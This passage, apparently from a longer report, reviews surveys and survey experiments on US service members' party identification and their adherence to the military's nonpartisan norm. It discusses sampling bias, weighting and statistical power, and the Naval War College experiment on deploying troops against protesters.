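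Some of the independents in the military sample may have leaned Republican, since 59% of them approved of Bush's performance, compared with 48% of civilian independents. Rank made only a small difference to opinions of Bush, but a larger one to views on conduct. In the whole sample, 55% thought it inappropriate to ask someone of equal rank to vote for a particular candidate, but 52% of the junior enlisted thought it was fine.

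### The Military Times polls

The best-known figures on troops' politics came from Military Times, which publishes Army Times and its sister papers for the other services and began polling its subscribers in 2003. According to Dawn's *US military more Republican, conservative than public* (2004), 933 of the 2,500 people who were sent the first questionnaire replied, and about two-thirds of the officers were Republicans.

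The papers also asked about candidates. Of 4,165 readers surveyed in 2004, 73% preferred Bush and 18% preferred John Kerry, though Carolina Journal's *Military Readers Offer Political Views* noted that these readers probably did not represent the whole military. In 2008, readers favored John McCain over Barack Obama by nearly three to one.

Over the same period, a shrinking share of the readers called themselves Republicans. Military Times' *Survey* (2013) describes the seventh annual poll, from about 2009, in which 41% of some 1,800 active-duty troops called themselves Republicans, down from 60% in 2004. The share of independents had nearly doubled, to 32%. Air Force Times' *Libertarians and independents are eroding the GOP's military support* (2016) reports that a September 2016 poll conducted with Syracuse University found about 43% Republicans and nearly 40% who belonged to neither major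 party.

A fall of 19 points among this many people is too large to be chance. Repeated polls of one readership also show change better than they show the level in the whole force, provided the readership stays the same. However, nine points of the fall came between 2008 and 2009, and such a sudden drop could reflect a change in who replied as well as a change in opinion. Dempsey describes a similar shift among senior Army officers. Their identification with the Republicans fell by 16 percent between 2004 and 2006, while the Democrats' share had risen only from 11% to 13% by 2007. Both accounts suggest that people stopped identifying with a party rather than switching to the other one.

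The polls give a misleading level of party support because their respondents don't match the force. Military Times released its raw data, and readers of Mystery Pollster (2006) compared the poll published in January 2006 with the military as a whole. Officers were about 45% of the respondents but only 15% to 20% of the military. The four lowest enlisted grades made up 51% of enlisted personnel but 11% of enlisted respondents, while the two highest made up 3% of personnel and 16% of respondents. About a fifth of the enlisted respondents had a college degree, which is rare in those ranks. Dempsey adds that the readers who answered in 2008 tended to be white.

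Subscribers also follow politics more closely than most troops. Air Force Times' *Troops see rising political tension in the ranks, poll shows* (2018) reports that 64% of respondents to the 2018 poll planned to vote in the midterm elections, nearly three times the 23% turnout that FVAP found for the previous midterms. People exaggerate their intention to vote, and political interest may have been higher in 2018, but these probably don't explain the whole difference. More than three-fourths of the same respondents said the military had become more politically polarized, which shows what attentive readers perceived but doesn't measure polarization itself.

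### How the mix of ranks changes the total

Suppose that 60% of officers are Republicans and 25% of enlisted people are. If *w* is the share of officers in the group, the overall Republican share is

*w* × 60% + (1 − *w*) × 25%.

In a force with 14% officers, this gives 8.4% + 21.5%, or about 30%. In a poll with 45% officers, it gives 27% + 13.75%, or about 41%. The poll's estimate is 11 points too high even though everyone answered honestly and each group's figure is correct.

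If a sample has too many officers, a pollster can give each officer less weight and each enlisted person more. This barely helps, though, if the enlisted people who reply are mostly senior sergeants and 50% of them are Republicans.

| Who is counted | Officers' share of the total | Republicans among the enlisted | Republicans overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole force | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| A poll with too many officers | 45% | 25% | 41% |
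| A poll with too many officers and senior sergeants | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| The same poll, reweighted to 14% officers | 14% | 50% | 51% |

The Military Times polls resemble the last two rows. Officers and enlisted readers gave nearly the same answers about party and the Iraq war, so reweighting by rank would have changed little. Mystery Pollster found this somewhat reassuring. Dempsey's survey gives reason for doubt, because it found officers twice as likely as enlisted soldiers to be conservative. The enlisted readers were probably too senior to represent enlisted personnel as a whole, as Military Times suspected.

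More detailed weighting, by individual grade, age and race, would work better. The Syracuse analysts weighted the 2016 results to match the military's demographics. But a 20-year-old corporal who answers a newspaper's political poll may not think like the corporals who ignore it, and weighting only counts that corporal's answers more heavily.

### Service members in a national election survey

*Are the U.S. Military's Nonpartisan Norms Eroding?* (Lythgoe 2022) follows the whole force and the public together over a long period, which none of the surveys above did. Lythgoe, a political scientist at the University of Kansas, used the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey (CCES), a large online survey of Americans that asks respondents whether they serve in the military. Lythgoe compared those who said yes with civilians from 2008 to 2018.

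Over that decade service members became more likely to identify with a party, but they did not become stronger partisans. Their political activity did not increase, but it came to exceed that of civilians, who had become less active. A researcher with only the 2018 figures could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the military had become newly politicized.

Lythgoe also found that newer members were more partisan and more active than both long-serving members and civilians of the same age. This is nearly the opposite of Dempsey's finding that the youngest and lowest-ranking soldiers were the least interested in politics. The rise in partisanship also conflicts with the Military Times polls, in which readers were moving away from the parties. Some of the conflict may come from differences in the years studied, the treatment of leaners, and who was in the samples.

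Very few Americans are on active duty, so even a huge national survey includes few service members. The *2010 FVAP Survey Report Data Release* from EVIC, an election research center at Reed College, mentions an analysis of CCES data that included only 51. With a sample that small, the margin of error around a share of 50% is 14 points. To detect a 10-point change between two waves, a researcher would need about 190 service members in each. Pooling the waves makes it easier to compare newer and older members, but the researcher then can't tell in which year something changed.

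Nobody checks whether respondents serve, and the military group is so small that even a low error rate matters. Suppose 50,000 people take a survey and 250 of them are service members. If one in 500 of the others mistakenly reports serving, about 100 civilians join the military group and make up more than a quarter of it. Random mistakes like these would make service members look more like civilians, so they would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

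A survey could give a misleading picture of the force if it misses some of its members. Paul Gronke, a political scientist who worked on the Triangle Institute surveys, notes in The American Prospect that a typical national survey misses anyone serving overseas or living on a base. An online survey can reach a barracks or a ship, but it still depends on people choosing to take part. Young soldiers who live in barracks and spend months in the field have little reason to, and the few who do may be unusually interested in politics. The civilians of the same age also chose to take part, which makes the comparison fairer, but only if interest in politics has the same effect in both groups. Dempsey's sample started from the Army's own list, so his account of the junior ranks deserves more weight, at least for 2004.

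### Training, departures or generation

If newer members really are more partisan, it matters why. Lythgoe takes the difference as a sign that longer service goes with stronger nonpartisan norms. Perhaps years of instruction and example weaken people's attachment to their party, in which case the military need only wait for its recruits to mature. *The Soldier and the Citizen*, Lythgoe's dissertation from the same year (2022), lends this some support. It finds that service members have partisan biases like other Americans, but that being reminded of the nonpartisan norm can reduce these biases.

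By contrast, about 70% of the Army officers in Urben's survey reported no change in party affiliation, and she told The World that officers' attitudes form fairly early in life. Training may still have an effect, since people can keep a party and care about it less. Military life can also push people toward a party. Dempsey told Columbia Magazine that many undecided cadets assume they will become Republicans because they are at West Point.

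Departures could produce the same difference even if no one changed their mind. Suppose that, of 100 recruits, 40 are Republicans, 30 are Democrats and 30 are independents, and that half the Democrats leave after their first term while everyone else stays. Of the 85 who remain, 35% are independents and 18% are Democrats, compared with 30% each at the start. Golby found some evidence that liberals leave at relatively high rates after their initial commitment, though he could not determine why. Such departures would make the long-serving group less partisan but more Republican, so its larger share of independents would be a poor sign of neutrality.

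The third possibility is that each generation joins with its own politics and keeps them. Dempsey thought this explained the Republican leanings of senior officers in 2004, who had joined in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the party had a strong advantage on defense. Officers who joined after 2001 were almost as likely to be Democrats as Republicans. In an earlier example, *Lost in the New Deal Realignment* (Norpoth 2020) uses Gallup polls from 1945 to 1953 to show that service in the Second World War, under Franklin Roosevelt, produced a generation of Democrats.

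Generational differences alone cannot explain Lythgoe's result, however, because the newer members were more partisan than civilians their own age. Partisan young people must also have been more likely than others to join the military or to take the survey.

Following each group of recruits through later waves would help test whether generation is the cause. If it is, people who joined around 2008 should be as partisan in 2018, after ten years of service, as they were at the start. If they have become less partisan, either training or departures could be responsible. The CCES data that Lythgoe used cannot separate these two explanations, because each wave has different respondents. Separating them would require repeated interviews with the same recruits, including those who quit.

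### Figures since 2018

No published estimate of the whole force's party loyalties for 2024 to 2026 appears to be as broad as these. After the 2024 election, the Pentagon's Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP) surveyed active-duty members about voting. Its *2024 PEVS ADM Technical Report* describes adjusting for people who did not respond and weighting to known population totals, the corrections the reader polls most needed. But Gronke observed that FVAP's regular surveys contain little information on party or ideology.

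The older numbers are a poor guide to how troops compare with the public now. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that a record 45% of American adults called themselves independents in 2025, while 27% named each party. The share of troops who were Republicans in 2016, 43%, is well above 27%, but it may not have held through three changes of president. The quickest way to update the comparison would be to extend Lythgoe's series, since the election survey it uses still runs, now as the Cooperative Election Study, and its data are public.

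## Surveys that ask about the norm itself

Researchers cannot learn from surveys of party identification whether officers still follow the nonpartisan norm, so they have also asked officers, cadets and retired generals about the norm directly. Urben took part in much of this work.

### Four ways to ask about a norm

A norm is shared, so it depends partly on what people believe about one another. In a survey, researchers can ask officers what they think is right, what they think their colleagues consider right, what they see colleagues do, and what they expect would happen to someone who broke the norm.

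| Subject | Sample question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What is right | Should active-duty members refrain from criticizing senior civilian officials in public? | Respondents know the approved answer |
| What colleagues think is right | Of ten officers in your class, how many would object if another officer endorsed a candidate online? | Respondents may guess badly |
| What colleagues do | Have you seen active-duty friends share insulting remarks about the president? | Many people can report the same offender |
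| What would bring punishment | If a major in your unit posted such a remark, would the commander reprimand him? | Few respondents have seen a case |

The questions about criticizing officials and about friends' remarks paraphrase items from the survey that Bryant, Swaney and Urben ran from 2017 to 2020 for *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint*. The other two questions are invented.

Answers to these questions can differ. Suppose 80 of 100 officers privately disapprove of partisan posts, but each believes that only 30 do. A survey of private opinion would find strong support for the norm, yet hardly anyone would object to a colleague's post, because each officer would expect to be in the minority. Conversely, if few officers care about the norm but all think their colleagues do, they will keep quiet about politics anyway.

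Most surveys of the norm have asked what respondents think is right or what they have seen friends do. The 2017–20 questionnaire asked respondents to guess whether most officers were Republicans, but not how many officers supported the norm or what happened to those who broke it.

Small differences in wording also matter. The same questionnaire asked whether retired officers should be free to express political views like any other citizen, and also whether it is appropriate for retired generals and admirals to do so. Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, since people often have a right to do things they ought not to do. Reporting only the first answer would make this person look like an opponent of the norm.

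### What cadets think is right

In December 2019 and January 2020, Urben, Risa Brooks and Michael Robinson, an Army officer teaching at West Point, surveyed 1,470 of the academy's second- and third-year cadets. Military Times (2020) reports that only 13% thought it acceptable for service members to discuss politics on social media. Only 11% would blame civilian policymakers for the outcome of wars, although many officers had blamed them for Vietnam. Urben saw these answers as a sign that West Point was teaching the norms successfully.

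West Point teaches cadets these norms, which makes their answers hard to interpret. A cadet who has recently learned that officers don't discuss politics online can give the right answer without caring much about the norm. In *What Makes a Military Professional?*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2022) therefore also looked for patterns across each cadet's answers and sorted the cadets' beliefs into five types, which they called orthodox, unorthodox, inconsistent, noncommittal and motivated. About a quarter of the cadets had "motivated" norms, meaning that they upheld a rule when it was convenient and dropped it when it conflicted with their party loyalties.

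That quarter is more worrying than the 13% who openly approved of discussing politics online, because a norm that people abandon whenever it would hurt their own party does little to protect the other party. Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2024) called this behavior "selective endorsement" in *Following Orders or Following the Oath?*, a later article on the same survey.

The survey's most widely reported result was that 28% of cadets would not resist civilian orders that threatened the country's democratic traditions. The survey also used a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without revealing who does. Brooks and colleagues report that many cadets supported following such orders when they could conceal their preference. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), an early paper on the survey, connects this finding to Janowitz's fear that a military separated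 from society could develop undemocratic attitudes.

Eugene Fidell, a specialist in military law, told Military Times that the question was vague, and his criticism is fair. Officers learn both to obey elected civilians and to defend the Constitution, and the question sets these duties against each other but leaves out whether the order is lawful. One cadet might imagine a lawful but unwise policy, while another imagines an order to cancel an election. They could give opposite answers even if they would act the same way in both situations.

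A question about the secretary of defense similarly mixes what respondents think is right with what they expect soldiers to do. Urben reports a survey of service academy cadets in which 57% agreed that the secretary should have served in uniform to be respected in the position. She takes this to imply that a secretary without military experience would not deserve respect from subordinates. But cadets who believe that soldiers ought to respect any secretary could also agree, if they expect that soldiers won't respect one who never served.

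Urben also cites a 2020 survey in which half of academy cadets thought having more retired generals and admirals as cabinet secretaries or senior appointees would be good for the country. A 1947 law bars recently retired officers from becoming secretary of defense, though Congress waived it for George Marshall, James Mattis and Lloyd Austin. Neither survey answer is partisan, but they suggest that many cadets doubt whether civilians without military experience should run the military, which is a problem for civilian control even if cadets feel the same way about both parties.

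Much of the detailed evidence on cadets comes from West Point, but researchers could survey the other academies too. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, has prepared questionnaires about honor and conduct systems for students at West Point and the Air Force, Coast Guard and Merchant Marine academies.

### Feeling superior to civilian society

Officers who look down on civilians may also resist being governed by them. Bryant, Swaney and Urben wanted to know how common such feelings were after a small volunteer force had fought the country's wars for nearly two decades while the public praised it from a distance. They asked respondents whether "military culture is generally superior to the rest of society today."

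*From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* reports that about a quarter agreed and 43% disagreed, which leaves about a third who were neutral or did not answer. Officers (27%) were slightly more likely to agree than cadets (22%). Conservatives (30%) were nearly twice as likely to agree as liberals (16%), as were white respondents (27%) compared with Black respondents (14%). Fewer than 100 Black officers and cadets took part, but the 13-point gap exceeds the margin of error of about 8 points. Bryant, Swaney and Urben suggest that people in the minority in the officer corps think less highly of military culture because they experience it differently.

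Earlier surveys produced higher figures. The Triangle Institute found that 77% agreed with its statement about adopting military values, and two-thirds of active-duty subscribers in a 2003 Military Times poll said that service members had higher moral standards than the nation. Someone who wishes civilians were more punctual and public-spirited can agree with the Triangle statement without thinking that military culture is better overall, so the difference between 77% and the 25% found twenty years later does not show that feelings of superiority fell by that much.

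The researchers also asked whether people who had not served should refrain from questioning or criticizing the military, partly because the White House press secretary had in 2017 called it "highly inappropriate" to debate a four-star general. The answers show that people can hold this view without considering military culture superior, and vice versa. Women were less likely than men to consider military culture superior (19% against 26%), but more likely to think that outsiders should not criticize the military (32% against 18%). Part of the gap on criticism arose because most of the women were cadets, who agreed more often than officers did. But among officers alone, 23% of women and 10% of men agreed.

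Urben writes that, within the officer corps, feeling superior to society correlates strongly with contempt for civilian leaders. This is a better reason for concern than the 25% figure alone, because an officer who despises civilian leaders may advise them badly or obey them grudgingly. But Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to call military culture superior, so party could explain some of the correlation, depending on which leaders the respondents had in mind. Contempt for politicians would weaken civilian control whether it was aimed at one party or both, but it would make the military partisan only if it was aimed at one.

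*From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* cites an earlier study by Urben in which Democratic Army officers were more likely than Republican ones to feel uncomfortable expressing their political views to coworkers and to say that other officers had encouraged them to vote a particular way. These answers suggest that the norm protected Democrats, the minority party among officers, less well than Republicans, though Democrats may also have been more likely to notice or remember pressure that went against their views.

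### What officers see their friends post

An officer who insults the president online may be violating Article 88's ban on contemptuous words, so few officers will admit to it in a survey. In the December 2015 survey of more than 500 cadets and National Defense University students, reported in *Like, Comment, Retweet*, Urben (2017) asked about friends' posts instead of respondents' own.

Most of the political activity respondents reported was fairly mild. Seventy-five percent had seen fellow officers share links to political articles or promote other people's political views, according to Air Force Times' *Study finds increased political activity on social media among military* (2017). A third regularly saw fellow officers advocate for a political figure, disparage a candidate or urge others to act on a political issue. The Pentagon's directive probably allowed many of these posts.

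Urben was more concerned about insults. In the survey, 35% said their active-duty friends had made or shared insulting, rude or disdainful remarks about specific elected leaders, 34% said the same about the president, and 50% had seen such remarks about politicians running for office. Respondents' civilian friends were about twice as likely to post rude remarks about elected leaders, but Urben points out that civilians have every right to do so. She rejects the defense that a personal page is private, because most service members' pages include photos of them in uniform, and friends can share a post with people its author has never met.

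Because Article 88 does not cover insults to challengers or remarks by enlisted people, the 50% figure includes remarks that broke the norm but not that law. The friends may have included sergeants as well as officers, so the survey does not measure the conduct of officers alone.

Asking about friends makes it easier to answer honestly, because respondents incriminate neither themselves nor anyone they name. It also covers people who would never fill in a political survey. But it counts an offender once for every friend who saw the post.

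Suppose a group has 100 officers, each of whom has 40 friends within the group. One officer posts an insult about the president, and all 40 of his friends see it. If a survey asks the officers whether a friend has insulted the president and everyone answers truthfully, 40% will say yes, although only 1% of the group has done so. If a second officer with 40 different friends does the same, 80% will say yes.

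The same arithmetic applies to Urben's results. If about 1.7% of military people posted insults and each respondent had 40 military friends chosen at random, half the respondents would have at least one friend who posted them. Her results are therefore compatible with a small number of offenders, but also with a larger one, since people miss posts, forget them, or have friends who hide them.

It would be better to ask respondents how many friends they have and how many of those friends posted such a remark in the past month. In the example with one offender, the 100 officers would report 40 sightings among 4,000 friendships, which gives the correct answer of 1%. Offenders with many friends would still count for more, but the estimate would be much closer to the truth.

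The share of people who see insults is still useful to know, since cadets learn what is normal partly by watching older officers. But respondents also differ in what they notice. Democrats and liberals in the survey were more likely to report rude remarks by military friends, and their military friends were also more politically diverse. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president at the time, so these respondents may have seen more hostile posts, or taken offense at remarks that Republicans considered fair comment.

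Urben reports that about a third of respondents saw disparaging remarks about the president and other elected leaders under both Obama and Donald Trump, which suggests that the behavior did not depend on which party was in power. The comparison is weakened by the questionnaire used from 2017, which asked whether people had *ever* observed friends making such remarks. Respondents surveyed under Trump could therefore answer yes because of an insult to Obama. The wording also makes improvement hard to detect, because someone who saw one insult years ago should keep answering yes.

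### Retired generals and admirals

Retired officers face few formal limits on political speech, so their conduct depends more on the norm. In *Speaking Out*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben (2023) asked retired flag officers (generals and admirals) how they saw the norm. The online survey went to 39 people between December 2020 and January 2021, and 23 (59%) completed it.

Nine of the 23 had held four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. Eighteen had served in the Army. Thirteen called themselves independents, six Republicans and one a Democrat. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks, choosing some who had been politically vocal and some who had not, and asked them to pass the survey on. If they did, more than 39 people may have received it, and the true response rate would be lower.

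The country has about 7,500 retired flag officers, and the researchers do not claim that 23 of them represent the rest. Each person in a group this small counts for more than 4 percentage points, so the written answers are more informative than the percentages.

Most respondents agreed that they and their peers follow unspoken codes of conduct when speaking about domestic politics. They also thought these codes should be looser than those for active-duty officers. One wrote that the "default setting" must be to stay out of politics, though not out of policy, and that each person must judge when to make an exception. A few wanted an absolute rule. One of them proposed that three- and four-star officers agree before promotion never to comment unless they run for office.

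Many respondents thought that a retired general who ran for office could speak freely, because he had openly become a politician. They were also more comfortable talking about foreign policy or the military than about domestic politics. A majority had written op-eds or given television interviews on foreign policy, and few felt uneasy about these activities. But 76% were uncomfortable with speaking at a candidate's rally, and 71% with endorsing a candidate. Respondents were closely divided on donating to a campaign and on publicly criticizing a politician for politicizing the military.

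The hardest disagreements were about emergencies. When asked what had brought them closest to speaking out, about two in five respondents cited recent events, such as the forcible removal of protesters from Lafayette Square, near the White House, in June 2020. Several said that their oath to the Constitution could require them to speak. Another said that most retired officers would agree it was right to speak out against Nazi Germany, but that having no guidance beyond such an extreme case was "profoundly unhelpful". It did not help people distinguish the retired general who led a "lock her up" chant at a party convention from Mattis, who criticized the attack on the Capitol.

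*Speaking Out* describes these results with two terms from research on international norms. "Concordance" is the extent to which members of a group share an expectation. "Validity" is the extent to which people subject to a norm accept its claims when they talk about it, whereas in survey research the word usually means that a question measures what it is meant to measure. The retired officers showed high concordance and validity in that most accepted that a norm against partisan speech exists and should exist.

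But people can agree on a principle and still disagree about when it applies. Brooks, Robinson and Urben rate norms on a scale from "robust" through "contested" to dead, based on how deeply people have absorbed them, how often people break them and what happens to those who do. They judge this norm to be contested, and its vague limits help explain why. Arguing about whether a case is an exception reminds people of the rule, but it also lets anyone avoid the rule by claiming an exception.

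The survey also gives some idea of the penalties for breaking the norm. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said that other retired officers had urged them to endorse a candidate, while 46% had been urged not to. When asked how their peers had reacted to their choices about speaking out, nearly half described the feedback as mostly supportive, about a fifth as mixed, and none as mostly negative. This suggests that a general who breaks the norm need not expect much criticism from the people he sees regularly. It does not show that the wider profession approves, because retired officers can choose their friends.

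Respondents rated peer pressure as the least important influence on their decisions, and the Constitution, democratic institutions and personal ethics as the most important. Brooks, Robinson and Urben doubt that people in such a hierarchical profession are so immune to pressure. They suspect social desirability bias, which would lead respondents to say they followed their conscience, a more flattering explanation than that old classmates asked them to sign.

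### Does professed support predict conduct?

These surveys offer only limited evidence that officers who support the norm act on it. Among the retired flag officers, 71% were uncomfortable with endorsing a candidate, yet 32% had endorsed one. *Speaking Out* treats such results as a sign that some officers set aside a norm they accept. But that group could be as small as 3% of respondents, because almost all the endorsers could belong to the 29% who had no objection to endorsements. In that case, beliefs would have predicted conduct very well. Each respondent answered both questions, so cross-tabulating the answers would show how many officers endorsed a candidate despite being uncomfortable with doing so.

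The activities that made the most people uncomfortable, such as speaking at rallies, were also the ones the fewest had tried, which suggests some connection between discomfort and behavior. People may avoid what they think is wrong, or they may come to approve of what they have already done.

Some officers break a norm they have defended in public. Admiral Michael Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, forcefully urged retired flag officers to stay out of partisan politics. After the Lafayette Square episode, he questioned Trump's leadership in an article titled "I Cannot Remain Silent." Mullen's support for the norm was presumably sincere, but it did not predict what he would do in a situation he considered exceptional.

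Support for the norm can also grow because conduct has worsened. In 2009, 68% of active-duty Army officers thought it proper for retired generals to express political views publicly, but only 49% did in the 2017–20 survey. *Speaking Out* suggests that officers may have been reacting to prominent endorsements and to the retired generals who spoke at both party conventions in 2016. Someone who tracked only professed support could mistake such a reaction to public violations for a recovery of the norm.

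Officers' predictions of their own behavior are even harder to check. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three war colleges in 2020 and 2021. About 55% said they would likely resign in protest if a civilian superior ordered them to politicize the military during civil unrest, even if the order was lawful. Only 18.4% of students at the colleges responded, and those with strong views on disobedience were probably more willing to take part.

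The article acknowledges that no prominent officer resigned in protest during Trump's first term. This does not prove that the 55% were exaggerating. The respondents were mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels who had not received such an order, and about half preferred to resign quietly, which outsiders might never notice. Still, it is much easier to choose resignation in a survey than to give up a career.

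The same difficulty arises in a poll of 818 active-duty service members (summarized in UMass Amherst, 2025). In the poll, 80% understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even when ordered to violate them. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab that ran the poll, said that whether they would actually disobey is "a murkier question" (quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*).

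Even sincere answers in the war college survey would be a mixed sign for elected government. Just over 87% of the officers thought a senior officer could sometimes disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order and remain loyal to a higher good. About 35% supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, which means carrying it out as slowly as possible. An officer who would resist a president's attempt to use the military for partisan purposes might use the same methods against a policy he merely considers wrong.

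The survey could not show whether officers would resist both parties equally, because the colleges agreed to take part only if the researcher did not analyze answers by demographic characteristics, including party. One war college dean feared politically motivated reprisals.

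## Experiments within surveys

Asking officers whether they would treat both parties alike reveals very little, because nearly all would say yes and many would believe it. Researchers can use a vignette experiment instead. They write two versions of a short scenario that differ only in which party is involved, and a computer randomly assigns each officer one version to read.

Random assignment makes the two groups of officers alike on average in rank, temperament and everything else, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the party in the scenario. Suppose 40% of officers would send troops against protesters from the party they oppose, but only 25% would do so against protesters from their own party. The 15-point difference measures partisan bias. An officer can't hide it by giving matching answers, because he never sees the other version. But the result is an average,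 so it can't show whether a particular officer is biased.

Adding a third version that names no party, and comparing it with the other versions, would separate favoritism toward one's own party from hostility toward the other, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers.

### The Naval War College experiment

In 2022 the political scientists Kolby Hanson and Austin Knuppe ran such an experiment on students at the U.S. Naval War College, where Hanson then taught. They describe it in *Who Would Support Deploying the Military to Domestic Protests?* (Hanson and Knuppe 2024). College staff sent out the online survey in May and September, and about 20% of the students replied, for a sample of 137 officers from all the services. Nearly all had served at least ten years. Just over 800 voters from an online panel had answered the same questions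 that March.

Hanson and Knuppe's *Supplementary Information* gives the officers' party split as 36.5% Republican, 22.6% Democratic and 40.9% independent. Earlier surveys of senior officers found that about 55% were Republicans. The difference may come from how the surveys classified independents who lean toward a party, from who chose to reply, or from a real change since 2020. Random assignment makes responses to the two versions comparable, but it doesn't make the officers who answered representative.

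Every respondent read two scenarios. In the first, the 2028 presidential election comes down to fewer than 1,000 votes in Wisconsin. Supporters of the losing candidate surround the state capitol to stop lawmakers from certifying the result and become increasingly violent. Some respondents read that the protesters were Republicans, and the others read that they were Democrats.

In the second scenario, activists occupy a park in Pittsburgh over a statue of a senator believed to have belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. A police officer kills one of the activists. Over the following week, protesters burn more than twenty shops and restaurants and beat five police officers. In one version the protesters are Democrats who want the statue removed, and in the other they are Republicans who want to keep it.

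After each scenario, Hanson and Knuppe asked whether respondents would support the president sending part of the Army's 101st Airborne Division to stop the protesters, with the governor's permission. They also asked about giving the police military-style weapons and about encouraging armed neighborhood groups to help.

| Response to the protests | Officers in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|
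| Send the Army | 23% | 67% |
| Give police military-style weapons | 64% | 53% |
| Encourage armed volunteers | 6% | 37% |

The officers were more willing than the public to arm the police heavily, but most of them opposed sending the Army, and more than half opposed it strongly.

The low response rate can't plausibly explain the 44-point gap over sending the Army. A fifth of the students replied, and 23% of them were in favor. For the whole student body to match the public, about 78% of the students who didn't reply would have to be in favor. The fact that officers are mostly college-educated men doesn't explain the gap either, since college-educated men in the public sample were even more supportive of sending troops than other people.

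The public's 67% is less reliable because it depends on the options the survey offered. Hanson and Knuppe did not include the National Guard, the part-time force that governors usually call on. *I'm from the Government, and I'm Here to Help*, by Blankshain, Cohn and Lupton, reports another experiment, which varied several features of a crisis at once, including who responded. People generally preferred the police or the National Guard to the regular military, and they were less supportive of intervening in protests than in natural disasters or terrorism. According to LSE's *The American public are skeptical of using the military* (2024), that 2020 survey of about 1,200 people showed that the public favored limited intervention in most cases. If Hanson and Knuppe had included the Guard, the public's answers might have been closer to the officers'.

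Officers with more than twenty years' service were less likely to favor sending the Army. In the capitol scenario, 13% of them favored it, compared with 28% of the others. In the riot scenario, the figures were 18% and 33%. Both differences slightly exceed the margin of error. Hanson and Knuppe attribute the differences to years of professional training and to the military promoting people who accept its norms. As with the newer and older members in Lythgoe's surveys, a single survey cannot separate these causes from each other or from differences between generations.

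The protesters' party had no significant effect on the officers' answers and little effect on the public's. Sixty-four percent of the public supported sending the Army against capitol protesters from the other party, and 60% supported sending it against protesters from their own. In the riot scenario, 73% supported sending it whichever party the protesters belonged to.

### How small a bias could the experiment detect?

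"No significant effect" can mean that officers have no bias or that the survey was too small to find it. Dividing 137 officers in two gives groups of about 68. If a quarter of officers favor sending troops, the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.25 × 0.75/68 + 0.25 × 0.75/68) ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 percentage points. A difference has to exceed 1.96 times this, about 15 points, to count as statistically significant. But an experiment would miss a true bias of exactly 15 points about half the time, because the measured difference would fall below the true one as often as above it. Researchers usually want to detect an effect at least 80% of the time, which requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is

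2.8 × 7.4 ≈ 21 points.

Each scenario could therefore reliably detect only a bias of about 20 points or more. If officers were 10 points more willing to send troops against the other party, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Combining the two scenarios would lower the smallest reliably detectable bias only to around 15 points.

The actual comparison may have been even weaker, because independents who lean toward neither party have no "own party" among the protesters. The percentages in Hanson and Knuppe's supplement correspond to 50 Republicans, 31 Democrats and 56 independents. Hanson and Knuppe count leaners as partisans in their main analysis, but if none of the 56 leaned, only 81 officers would remain in the comparison. With about 40 in each group, one scenario could reliably detect only a bias of about 27 points or more.

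The supplement also breaks down officers' support for sending the Army by whether the protesters belonged to their own party. Support was 19% and 27% in the capitol scenario, and 31% and 26% in the riot scenario. Chance would tend to produce differences in opposite directions like these if there were no bias, and they make a very large bias unlikely. But they can't rule out a bias of 10 points, which would matter a great deal if officers had to decide how quickly to send soldiers to a disputed election.

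Researchers would need nearly 600 officers to reliably detect a 10-point bias and about 2,350 to detect a 5-point bias. The 1,100 officers in the Triangle Institute study would have been enough to detect a bias of about 7 points. The easiest improvement would be to run the same experiment at several war colleges and combine the results.

Comparing how officers treat their own party and the other one also doesn't show whether the officer corps as a whole favors one side, which matters to the protesters. Suppose every officer with a party were 20 points more willing to send troops against the other party. Among 50 Republicans and 31 Democrats, most of these biases would cancel out, and Democratic protesters would be only about 5 points more likely to face troops than Republican ones. In a corps with eight Republicans for every Democrat, as in the Triangle study, the same individual bias would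 produce a gap of about 16 points.

The riot scenario is also flawed because its versions differ in the protesters' cause as well as their party. An officer might judge people defending a Klansman's statue differently from people who want it removed, whatever their party. In addition, as the supplement prints the versions, only the Republican one includes a sentence about protesters marching to City Hall and refusing to cooperate with the police. These differences could create the appearance of bias or hide real bias, so the capitol scenario is the better test.

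### What the officers thought about the law

While the survey was running, several officers wrote to Hanson and Knuppe to object that such deployments are illegal under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The act restricts using the Army to enforce the law at home, but it has large exceptions, such as the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops in some emergencies. Hanson and Knuppe had written the scenarios with these exceptions in mind, so that the deployments would probably be lawful.

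Mistaking a lawful deployment for an illegal one affects how the 23% should be interpreted. An officer who opposes sending troops because he thinks it is a crime is obeying the law as he understands it, and might change his mind if a military lawyer corrected him, while one who knows it is lawful and still objects is relying on a professional norm. The mistake could also hide partisan bias, because an officer who thinks every such deployment is illegal will reject both versions regardless of how he feels about the protesters.

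Hanson and Knuppe think that norms matter more than misinformation. They argue that if officers had picked up the legal mistake early in training, they would hold it regardless of how long they had served, yet opposition was stronger among those with longer service. They also found that veterans and people with friends or family in the military were about as willing to send troops as other civilians. The finding about veterans is fairly weak evidence, since the public sample included only about 70 of them, and most veterans were enlisted and never attended a war college. The argument about length of service is better, though longer-serving officers may have heard the same mistaken legal lesson more often.

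A second random assignment could show whether officers opposed the deployment because they mistakenly thought it was illegal. Half the officers would read that government lawyers had confirmed the deployment was legal, and the other half would read nothing about the law. If support were much higher in the first group than in the second, the mistake would explain much of the opposition.

### From a scenario to a real order

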